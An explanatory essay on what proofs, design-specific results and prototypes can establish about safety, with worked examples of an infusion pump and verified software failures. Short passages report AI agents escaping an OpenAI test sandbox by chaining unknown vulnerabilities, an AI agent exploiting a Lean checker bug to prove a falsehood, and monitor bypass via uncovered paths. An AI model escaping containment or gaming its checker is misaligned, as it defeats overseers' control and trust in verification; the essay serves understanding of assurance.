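# Conditional theorems, architecture-dependent claims and prototypes as evidence for safety

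## What a safety claim says and what can support it

A safety claim states that a given system, used in given conditions, will not cause a given harm, or will cause it only below a stated rate. Manufacturers make such claims about aircraft, railway signals and medical devices, and developers have begun to make them about AI systems. Nobody can observe a system's whole future before deciding whether to use it, so the claim needs other support. That support may be a mathematical proof that the system is safe if certain premises hold, a result that holds only for one design or one particular machine, or a prototype (an early working version) that has done no harm so far. Formal verification (the mathematical proof that a program or circuit behaves as it should), reliability statistics and safety engineering address what each kind of support establishes.

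One example is an infusion pump that feeds a drug through a tube into a patient's vein and must never deliver more than 100 ml in a session. A sensor measures the volume delivered so far. A controller checks that measurement once a second and orders the motor to stop when it reaches 98 ml. The claim "the pump is safe" is too vague for any test or proof to settle.

### The four parts of a claim

The international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out much the same requirements for AI. The developer has to specify the AI system together with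 the software and staff around it, the setting, the time window, the catastrophe in question and an acceptable probability of that catastrophe (0.1% in the paper's example).

A safety claim has four main parts: the system, the conditions of use (including duration), the harm, and the tolerated rate. For the pump, the system is this model with its tubing and firmware. The conditions are one session on a hospital ward, with the fluids and temperatures that the manual allows. The harm is delivery of more than 100 ml, and the tolerated rate is zero. Omitting any of these parts changes what evidence would support the claim.

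Suppose the maker has shown that the controller's code issues the stop order every time the reading reaches 98 ml. That is a fact about the code, and the pump may still over-deliver because the motor coasts after the order arrives or the sensor reads low. The blog post *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". She attributes accidents largely to unintended interactions among components, which inspecting the components one at a time will miss. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard also counts the people needed to operate a system as part of the complete system.

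If a safety claim omits the conditions of use, it covers every possible use of the pump, and no evidence could support a claim that broad. More often, readers fill in conditions that the testers never tried, such as a thicker fluid, a cold room or a five-year-old sensor. The conditions also include how long the system will run. Clymer and colleagues would require a new assessment whenever a developer wants to keep an AI system running past the period that the original safety case covered.

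The harm needs to be specified just as carefully. A limit on volume prevents overdose only if the drug has the expected concentration. At double strength, 60 ml might be too much, even if the proof about volume is flawless. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to break down "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete outcomes, such as the AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) leaving the server, which an evaluator can at least look for.

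The tolerated rate is partly a matter of choice. ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so experiments on a pump can't determine it. Once chosen, though, the rate strongly affects what evidence can support the safety claim. "Never" differs in logical form from "in fewer than one session in a million", even though the two seem similar.

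### Universal and existential statements

The claim that the pump never delivers more than 100 ml covers every session that the conditions allow, so one session of 101 ml refutes it. A thousand sessions within the limit do not establish it, because the next one may differ from all of them in some way that matters.

Computer science has an exact version of this idea. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the runs that have the property. A safety property forbids some "bad thing". Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ. Then a property P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P,

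there is some i such that σᵢ followed by β lies outside P, for every possible continuation β.

A run that breaks the rule breaks it at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. For example, a session fails as soon as the delivered volume passes the pump's 100 ml limit, and stopping the motor a second later does not remove the drug from the patient.

The technical term "safety" covers more than the everyday word. For example, the paper counts serving customers in the order they arrive as a safety property. A safety property doesn't require anything useful to happen, so a pump that never starts satisfies the 100 ml limit. The hospital also wants the dose to arrive, and Alpern and Schneider call the requirement that "something good eventually happens" a liveness property. No finite part of a run can refute a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later.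 They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the two require different methods of proof. Evidence that the pump stops in time is therefore not evidence that it delivers the dose.

Kang and Kim (2026) describe the asymmetry in the language of logic in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. A Π₁ statement has the form "every case passes this check", where the number of cases is unlimited and a computer can finish each check in finitely many steps. A Σ₁ statement has the form "at least one case passes this check". "No input ever makes this program cause harm" is Π₁, and its denial, "an attack on this program exists", is Σ₁. One case that passes the check, called a witness, is enough to prove a Σ₁ statement, so a working attack proves that an attack exists. "This can be built" has the same existential form, and one working example proves it,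 although the check is a physical trial rather than a computation.

Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need every one to be right.

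The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can sometimes try them all. The result is conclusive because the tester knows the list is complete. Suppose the pump's sensor can report only a few thousand distinct values. A tester can feed each of them to the controller and confirm that every value from 98 ml upwards produces a stop order. That amounts to a proof of this one step, but it does not cover what the fluid does between two checks or how the motor behaves. Kang and Kim acknowledge that, strictly speaking, any real computer is finite too, since a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. But no one can work through all the states of a machine with billions of bits, so for practical purposes they treat the safety of a real machine as a Π₁ statement.

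Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the mechanism, as a proof does, rather than treat it as a black box. Typically the prover looks for a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the harm. Such an argument covers every run without executing any of them.

Could a clever enough search for attacks do the same job? Kang and Kim prove that it cannot do so in general. Imagine a procedure that proposes attacks on a program, tries them, and gives up after a set number of attempts. When it reports a working attack, the report is correct. But under fairly mild assumptions, Turing's theorem on the halting of programs implies that no procedure sorts all programs correctly into safe and unsafe. It follows that the search reports "none found" for infinitely many programs that do have an attack. A better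 search finds more of the attacks within its budget, and its silence still looks the same whether no attack exists or the right one has not come up yet. (The theorem is about one procedure applied to all programs. It does not stop an engineer from proving one particular program safe.)

Their example is the breach of July 2026, in which AI agents escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents needed only one way out, which they found by chaining together several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

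Whether testing can support a safety claim depends heavily on the failure rate that the claim tolerates. Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only if someone has a derivation of it, with no degrees in between. This standard suits a claim that something never happens. It suits a claim with a tolerated rate above zero much less well, because a single failure no longer refutes such a claim and results without failures begin to count as evidence for it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one result can shift belief when the budget for red-teaming (trying to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour) is fixed. Above a calculable harm rate, a set of tests with no failures is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure, which reverses the usual asymmetry. Below that rate, no benchmark of feasible size gives the required evidence of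 safety, assuming a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. The boundary falls as 1/n, where n is the size of the benchmark, so a tenfold lower rate requires about ten times as many tests. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Three classes of evidence

A conditional theorem is a proved statement of the form "if these premises hold, the system is safe". For the pump it might read:

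*If the sensor's error, the flow rate and the motor's stopping delay all stay below stated limits, and the check runs every second, then no session delivers more than 100 ml.*

The theorem covers every session, including those no tester has thought of, but it does not establish its own premises. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the conclusion, and sound only if the premises are also true. A correct proof makes the argument valid. According to Kang and Kim, the remaining risk lies in the proof checker, the consistency of the underlying theory, the definitions, and the fit between the mathematical model and the machine in use. A theorem can still be useful if its premises are slightly false. The forum post *why theorems a brief defence* gives the example of a proof that some software is corrigible (open to correction by its operators) in a world that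 obeys Newton's physics. Although the real world is quantum-mechanical, the proof could still be strong evidence that the software is corrigible, depending on the details.

An architecture-dependent claim holds only for systems built in a particular way, or running on particular hardware or software:

*In pumps with this sensor, this controller and this motor, the motor stops soon enough after the order that no session delivers more than 100 ml.*

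If the maker switches to a cheaper motor that coasts for longer, the claim no longer has support. The new pump may be safe, but nobody has shown it. Measurements, analysis or a proof could each support a claim of this class, which is distinguished by the limit on which pumps it covers.

A prototype is a working early version of a system, built to learn whether and how well an idea works. The matching statement is a report of what happened:

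*A pump built to this design has run a series of trial sessions, and none of them delivered more than 100 ml.*

The passed tests are enough to establish the existential claim that such a pump can be built and can stop in time. They do not establish the universal claim, because there are only finitely many of them. How far they support a claim about a rate depends on the number of sessions and on how closely those sessions resemble real use.

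No standard sorts evidence into exactly these classes. ISO/IEC/IEEE treats evidence as the data an argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. Clymer and colleagues sort arguments by why an AI system would not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, other measures prevent it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list seven families of evidence in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, including formal methods, expert judgement and operational data, and expect them to overlap. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, usually draws on several kinds of evidence.

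The three classes have no fixed order of strength. If the premise about the pump motor's stopping delay is a guess, the theorem may be worse support than a long record of sessions on a ward. The classes also serve different needs. Someone who wants to know what the stop rule guarantees, and under what conditions, needs the theorem. A buyer considering another motor needs to know which pumps the result covers. Someone who doubts that the device can work at all needs to see one working.

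A claim can be both a conditional theorem and architecture-dependent. Suppose an engineer uses one processor's instruction timings to prove that the volume check always finishes within its allotted second. The result is conditional because the timings are among its premises, and architecture-dependent because another processor has different timings. Similarly, prototype sessions run with one motor are at best indirect evidence about a pump with a different motor.

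## Conditional theorems: what a proof with premises establishes

A correct proof shows that its conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't show that the premises are true. Take the valid argument "Every infusion pump stops the moment it receives the order; this is an infusion pump; so this pump stops the moment it receives the order." If this pump coasts for half a second, the first premise and the conclusion are both false. But a false premise doesn't guarantee a false conclusion, because this pump might stop at once even if others coast. Finding a false premise therefore removes one reason to believe the conclusion, but denying the conclusion requires separate evidence.

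### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve, has a standard form for such arguments. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in 1997, and together with two co-authors they condensed it in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000). The form uses three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines for its students. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is anyway, whatever the machine does. A specification describes behaviour that an engineer can build directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. The argument succeeds if the domain knowledge and the specification together entail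 the requirement:

domain knowledge, specification ⊢ requirement

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in the course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

For the infusion pump, the requirement is that no more than 100 ml enters the patient's vein in a session. The specification is that the controller reads the sensor once a second and orders the motor to stop when the reading is 98 ml or more. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, asks that a specification give the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. This one does, because a programmer can write the controller's code without knowing how far the motor coasts. But someone has to know how far it coasts, because the requirement is about the patient, and the code affects the patient only through the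 sensor, the motor and the fluid.

### The proof for the pump

The pump theorem has four premises:

1. The sensor under-reads by at most 1 ml.
2. The fluid never flows faster than 0.5 ml per second, even while the motor coasts.
3. The controller checks the reading every second and orders a stop at 98 ml or more.
4. The motor stops within 1 second of the order.

Consider the last check that did not lead to a stop order. The reading was below 98 ml, so the true volume was below 99 ml. At most 0.5 ml flows in the second before the next check. At that check the controller orders a stop, and at most another 0.5 ml flows before the motor obeys. The total therefore cannot exceed

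98 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 100 ml.

Writing out the proof also reveals three unlisted premises. The motor must not restart by itself, all the fluid must pass the sensor, and the count must begin at zero.

Suppose an engineer discovers that old sensors can under-read by up to 3 ml. The same calculation gives 98 + 3 + 1 = 102 ml, so the theorem no longer guarantees the limit. This doesn't show that any session exceeds 100 ml. An old sensor may under-read by only 0.5 ml on most days, and many sessions end long before 98 ml. To show harm, the engineer would need, for example, a sensor that does under-read by 3 ml near the threshold, so that the patient has received 101 ml when the reading reaches 98. The maker can restore the guarantee by lowering the threshold to 96 ml.

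The same thing happens in real code. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. One of their examples is a short function that finds the remainder when a number x is divided by 3,329. Their theorem's premise is that x is less than 6,658 (twice 3,329), and its conclusion is that the function returns the correct remainder without crashing. The theorem doesn't cover values of 6,658 or more. If x is 10,000, the function still returns the right answer, 13, but if x is 20 trillion, it fails because an intermediate product no longer fits in 64 bits.

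### Kinds of root premise

A root premise is one that the argument uses but does not prove. Discharging it means replacing the assumption with a proof or with evidence. What proof or evidence would suffice depends on the kind of premise.

The sensor's error, the flow rate and the motor's delay are physical quantities that engineers can measure, but measurements on today's pumps don't establish how a sensor will behave in five years.

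Other root premises are mathematical statements that nobody has proved. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do harm only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and many people would be comfortable running it even though the conjecture is unproved. Cryptography relies on similar premises. Ho and colleagues proved that SymCrypt correctly implements ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. The proof does not show that ML-KEM itself is secure. That depends on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard but have not proved to be.

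Some premises are idealisations known to be false. No real controller checks at intervals of exactly one second, and no processor stores a volume with unlimited precision. Engineers don't need to test whether such a premise is true, but they can ask whether the error matters. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a theory or model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the required precision. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is adequate in many situations but not for calculating electron orbitals.

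Finally, some root premises are choices about what "safe" means, such as setting the limit at 100 ml or counting a session as starting when the nurse presses a button. No experiment could show these choices to be false, but they can be bad, and they are hard to write down exactly. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 write formal specifications for real software bug reports. Only 56% of the specifications passed the researchers' audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, so a wrong program could have satisfied them.

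### Where doubt remains after a proof

Even after a computer has checked an engineer's proof of a safety statement, Kang and Kim locate the remaining risk in four places: the checker, the theory, the definitions and the fit. Each calls for different precautions.

The checker is a program and may have bugs. In 2026, for example, an AI agent exploited a bug in the proof assistant Lean to derive a falsehood. Passing tests cannot establish that a checker accepts only genuine proofs, because that claim is universal, like a safety claim. Kang and Kim suggest running a second, independently written checker, proving the checker correct in a further theory, or keeping it small enough for people to read.

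The logical theory (the axioms and rules in which the proof is written) might be inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. For safety statements of the form "no run ever causes this harm", Kang and Kim show that consistency is also enough for a proved statement to be true. Suppose the theory proved such a statement and the statement were false. Then some run would cause the harm within a finite number of steps, and the theory could prove this by following those steps. It would prove both the statement and its denial, so it would be inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so consistency must remain a premise. But every proof in the theory shares this premise, and mathematicians have studied it for a century. For most engineers, it is the least of the four worries.

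The definitions may not mean what a reader thinks they mean. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) examines OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which an AI agent proves that open-source software never crashes. The agent's theorems are about fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers wrote to feed random data into a software library. One example in the paper is a library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. Its harness reads only once before closing the block, and OSS-Verify can prove that the harness never crashes on inputs below 64 MB. But suppose another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block. The second read runs 16 bytes past the end, because the library limits each request to the block's total size rather than to the bytes that remain. The proof is correct, but the theorem doesn't cover this serious bug because the harness never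 reads twice.

A proof cannot establish that its model matches the real system, so someone has to compare the two. In the breach of July 2026, OpenAI's tests treated the package registry (a server that supplies software components) only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests elsewhere. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the tests' assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

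An engineer can often choose whether a doubt is about a premise or about fit. The pump theorem above has the sensor's error limit as an explicit premise. If the mathematical model instead contained a sensor that never errs by more than 1 ml, the same doubt would be about fit. Kang and Kim say that many proofs can share everything except the fit, which has to be examined again for each deployed system. This seems right for the checker and the theory, but less convincing for the definitions, because a pump and a railway signal need different definitions of harm.

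### Listing what a proof assumes

Software can help find a proof's assumptions. In Lean, a command prints every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. Lean's reference manual tells users to run this command and check that only three standard axioms appear. Roughly, these axioms let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as identical.

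Any other entry in the printout is a warning. Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean converts into an axiom, so the gap appears in the printout. A different entry appears if the proof relied on running compiled code, in which case the reader has to trust the compiler as well. Otherwise, the author declared an axiom of their own, and the theorem holds only relative to that axiom.

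The printout does not include the theorem's own hypotheses. In a discussion between Pechersky and Rute (2022), Pechersky proved in Lean that 3 = 4 on the hypothesis that 1 = 2, and the command reported no axioms. The printout for a pump theorem that assumes a perfect sensor could also show no axioms, so a reader also needs to check the theorem's statement.

A clean printout also proves little if the author might be cheating. Buzzard, Nash and Wieser (2023) discussed a trick that made Lean accept a proof of a plain falsehood and list no axioms for it. Nash thought some trust in the people who write the code was unavoidable. Rute (2025) proposed a separate checking tool that would not rely on the printing command, which might have bugs. The tool would also compare the statement the author proved with a reference copy of the one they were supposed to prove.

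Many assumptions lie outside the logic, so authors have to list them by hand. Ho and colleagues do this well. Their theorems cover 16,700 lines of code in the programming language Rust. They say they trust the Rust compiler, the two tools that translate Rust into Lean, Lean's checker, and two proof procedures that run compiled code. They also trust their descriptions of processor instructions, which they copied from the manufacturers' manuals, and they assume that other programs call the verified functions only with permitted inputs. They also say that their theorems do not cover side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, from which an attacker might learn a secret.

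A list like this also shows what readers don't need to trust. AI agents wrote most of the proofs for SymCrypt, but their reliability hardly matters because Lean checks every step. Human reviewers can concentrate on the specification. To help them, Ho and colleagues match the specification line by line to the published standard, run it on the standard's official test cases, and prove facts that should follow from it, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

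Ma and colleagues turned 500 real programming tasks into tasks with machine-checked proofs. They proved only the new or changed code correct, and summarised the existing functions it calls in axioms, which the proofs assume. A program tests each axiom on random and hand-picked inputs, and a single violation sends the axiom back for revision. Their overall guarantee is that the Python patch passes the task's hidden tests if an implementation verifies against the specification under the axioms and the patch is equivalent to that implementation. They acknowledge that no formal proof can establish that the specification matches what people wanted, that the axioms match the existing functions, or that the verified implementation matches the Python patch.

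### How doubts add up

Once the premises are on a list, an engineer can ask how much doubt they pass on to the conclusion. If the premises entail safety, the system is safe in every situation in which they all hold. The probability of safety is therefore at least the probability that all the premises are true. Write uᵢ for the probability that premise i is false. The chance that at least one of n premises is false is no greater than the sum of these doubts, so

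P(safe) ≥ P(all premises true) ≥ 1 − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ).

Adams and Levine (*Synthese*, 1975) state the result as a general theorem: in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If an engineer doubts each of the pump's four premises at 1%, the pump is safe with a probability of at least 96%. This bound holds whether or not the doubts are independent. If they are, the probability that all four premises hold is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%. If the premises fail only together, perhaps because worn-out pumps violate all of them, it is 99%. Doubt about the proof itself adds a fifth term to the sum.

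The bound weakens as premises are added, and with a hundred premises that are each 99% certain it falls to zero. A lottery with 100 tickets and one winner shows that the conclusion's probability can actually be that low. The premise "this ticket loses" is 99% certain for each ticket, but the conclusion that all the tickets lose is certainly false.

The 96% is a degree of confidence that the guarantee applies, not the share of sessions that are safe. If the sensor limit is wrong for this model of pump, it may be wrong in every session. 96% confidence in the premises is also not enough by itself to support a claim that at most one session in a million causes harm.

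The bound also treats every false premise as if harm were certain to follow. A fuller calculation allows for the chance that things go well anyway. Ord and colleagues work this out for catastrophic risks. Let C be the catastrophe and S the statement that the argument for safety is sound. An expert's calculation gives only P(C | S), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

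P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S).

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a hundred if it is flawed. Then

P(C) ≈ 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is one in a hundred thousand, or about ten thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for the risk given a flaw, and get just over one in a million. They admit that the risk given a flaw is the hardest of the numbers to estimate, and the answer changes in proportion to it.

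A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. Biomedical papers are not proofs, so the comparison is rough. They also examine an argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, would not create a form of matter that could consume the Earth. The physicists put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument with around 30 steps. Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument, which is over a million times larger than the risk they calculated.

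*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has a more extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure shows little about the actual risk except that it is almost zero if the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is close to zero, an error in the argument is unlikely to mean that the true risk is lower, because practically any other value is higher. They add that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has three layers. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate quickly. If they did not, they probably could not shed their electric charge either, which they would need to do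 to be dangerous. If both arguments failed, such black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof makes a mistake in the calculation very unlikely, but it does little to rule out flaws in the theory or the model.

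### Contradictory premises and nearly true ones

A theorem can also be correct but establish nothing, because its premises contradict each other. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Contradictory premises can't all be true, so no situation makes them true and the conclusion false, and every conclusion therefore follows from them. Suppose an engineer adds a line from another manual to the pump's premises, saying that the fluid always flows at 0.6 ml per second or more. This contradicts the limit of 0.5. The engineer can now prove both that no session exceeds 100 ml and that every session does, and a proof checker will accept both proofs.

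A contradiction can be hard to spot in a long list of premises. The usual way to rule one out is to find a situation in which all the premises hold, such as a single pump session with a flow of 0.4 ml per second and a good sensor. One example is enough, because compatibility requires only that the premises can all hold together.

Ma and colleagues instead check that the original, buggy code fails to verify. If the axioms contradicted each other, the buggy code could be proved correct too. They also change the correct code one operator at a time and require most of the altered versions to fail, which catches specifications that are consistent but too weak.

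Slightly false premises are much less of a problem, at least for the pump. If the controller checks every 1.01 seconds instead of every second, the worst case rises from 100 ml to 100.005 ml. The guarantee technically fails, but the extra 0.005 ml is harmless. The conclusion changes in proportion to the error, so the maker can lower the threshold to 97.9 ml and prove the original limit from weaker premises that real pumps satisfy.

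This works only if small errors in the premises have small effects. A single even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would make the program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture dangerous, even if trillions of others fit the pattern. Similarly, in security, Kang and Kim observe that a monitor that blocks forbidden actions contains a program only if every path out goes through the monitor. If 999 of 1,000 paths do, the premise is nearly true, but an attacker will look for the remaining one.

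### The dispute over imperfect premises

AI safety researchers disagree about whether theorems with imperfect premises are worth having. Sceptics worry most about what a theorem leaves out. For example, a proof that a certain training method always produces an AI model that accepts correction might treat training as a smooth path. Real training moves in small jumps, and at some critical point a jump could take the model in a direction the smooth path never would. Every step of the proof could still be correct, and a proof checker would accept it. Sceptics would rather spend the effort on ways to try systems out, observe what goes wrong and fix it.

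The defenders reply that this is an example of badly chosen premises. They would start with weak premises that describe the real world, test the theorems against experiments, and only then build on them. They also want a guarantee for conditions that nobody has tried, which observation can't supply. Such a guarantee matters most if there may be no second attempt. But the reply depends on someone being able to check the premises in those untried conditions, which may be the hard part.

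Results from ordinary software give some support to both sides. Ma and colleagues used formal verification to show that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification raised the share of tasks it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%, but when it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Lim and colleagues warn that a "verified" label can create a false sense of assurance if the theorem covers only one way of using a library. They propose proving better theorems, about harnesses that model every permitted way of using it.

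Much of the dispute is about whether the premises are easier to establish than safety is directly. For the pump they are, because measuring a sensor on a workbench is far easier than watching millions of sessions. A theorem of this kind should raise someone's confidence if they are surer of its premises than they previously were of the pump's safety. At the other extreme, "if nothing ever goes wrong with this pump, no session delivers more than 100 ml" is true, but its premise is at least as hard to establish as its conclusion.

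## Where proved systems have failed

In most of the best-known failures of proved systems, the proof was correct, but a premise was false or the fault lay in a part of the system that the theorem didn't cover. In some recent failures, the proof or the program that checked it was at fault.

### Wi-Fi and SIKE

Under WPA2, the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, a phone and a router exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side is really communicating with the other. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven still found a way to read encrypted traffic, which they called a key reinstallation attack.

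The attacker stops the phone's fourth message from reaching the router. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again, and the phone responds by installing the same key a second time. Installing a key resets the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different, so the phone encrypts new packets with a stream of bits that it has already used. Write K for that stream, P₁ and P₂ for two messages, and ⊕ for adding bits without carrying. The phone sends P₁ ⊕ K and P₂ ⊕ K, and the attacker can add the two to cancel K:

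(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

Anyone who knows or guesses one of the messages can now work out the other.

The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem still holds. The false premise was that a secret key and correct identities are enough to keep the traffic private. They aren't enough if the phone reinstalls a key it is already using, and the mathematical model of the handshake did not include key installation.

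SIKE, by contrast, failed because its security proof relied on a false assumption. Like ML-KEM, it was a method for agreeing on secret keys that was meant to withstand quantum computers. Its designers had proved that it was secure if no computer could solve a certain problem about maps between elliptic curves in a reasonable time. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, also of KU Leuven, published a fast solution. It recovered the secret key for the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Earlier that month the US standards agency NIST had advanced SIKE to another round of its competition for new encryption standards.

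The attack didn't disprove the theorem either. It is still true that if the problem is hard, SIKE is secure, but the problem isn't hard. Most of the evidence that it was hard came from cryptographers having studied the underlying scheme for 11 years without finding a serious attack. The attack depended on extra information that SIKE publishes about its secret maps. Without that information, the general problem of finding such maps still seems to be hard. The designers had assumed that the problem stays hard even when the information is public, which is a stronger premise than the one with the best evidence behind it.

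### Three verified distributed systems

To learn where proved systems usually fail, someone has to search a whole set of them rather than rely on individual cases like these. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. All three are research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data, and all three have machine-checked proofs that clients see the data change in a consistent order. Over more than eight months of reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs.

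Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's server relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of one arrived. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its state every 1,000 events but erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can drop or duplicate packets. In one test, a duplicated packet let a client see a reply without the request that had prompted it.

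None of this contradicted the theorems, which were conditional on the network and disk behaving as the proofs assumed. One crash did occur inside code that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that called itself repeatedly ran out of memory. The proof did not cover memory use.

Two more bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its code for discarding duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because applications generally rely on that guarantee. The released version did discard duplicates, so the danger was that a later programmer might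 break this feature and assume the verifier would detect the mistake. In Chapar, a check in an example client repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these bugs could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs. None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, even though the researchers looked specifically for such bugs. They found that protocol bugs were common in unverified systems, including mature ones. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs.

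Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising too far from three systems and 16 bugs. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base (everything a proof relies on without proving it correct). But their result can help people with limited time for testing decide where to look, because the bugs were concentrated in the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools. These typically came to a few hundred lines each, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. The team built a toolkit for testing them, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

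### CompCert and lean-zip

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so if the compiler has a bug, what was proved about the original program may not hold for the translation. CompCert is a compiler for the C language with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers and ran the translations. If one translation gave a different result from the rest, its compiler probably had a bug.

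"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, including some in every compiler tested. Six bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for translation, made the compiler silently produce wrong code. CompCert's correctness proof did not cover the front end. One of these bugs made a short function return 0 instead of 1 because the compiler treated a negative number as positive in a comparison. Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which did not require a certain number to fit in 16 bits. The assembler rejected the resulting code, so this false premise did no harm.

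The comparison with other compilers is more informative than the bug count. Yang and colleagues tuned Csmith to find bugs in the middle end, where a compiler rewrites programs to make them faster. They found 49 such bugs in GCC and 75 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, and some in every other compiler they tested except CompCert. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer find any cases where its development version produced wrong code. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which probably explains part of the difference. But its proofs covered the middle end, where every other compiler tested had bugs. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

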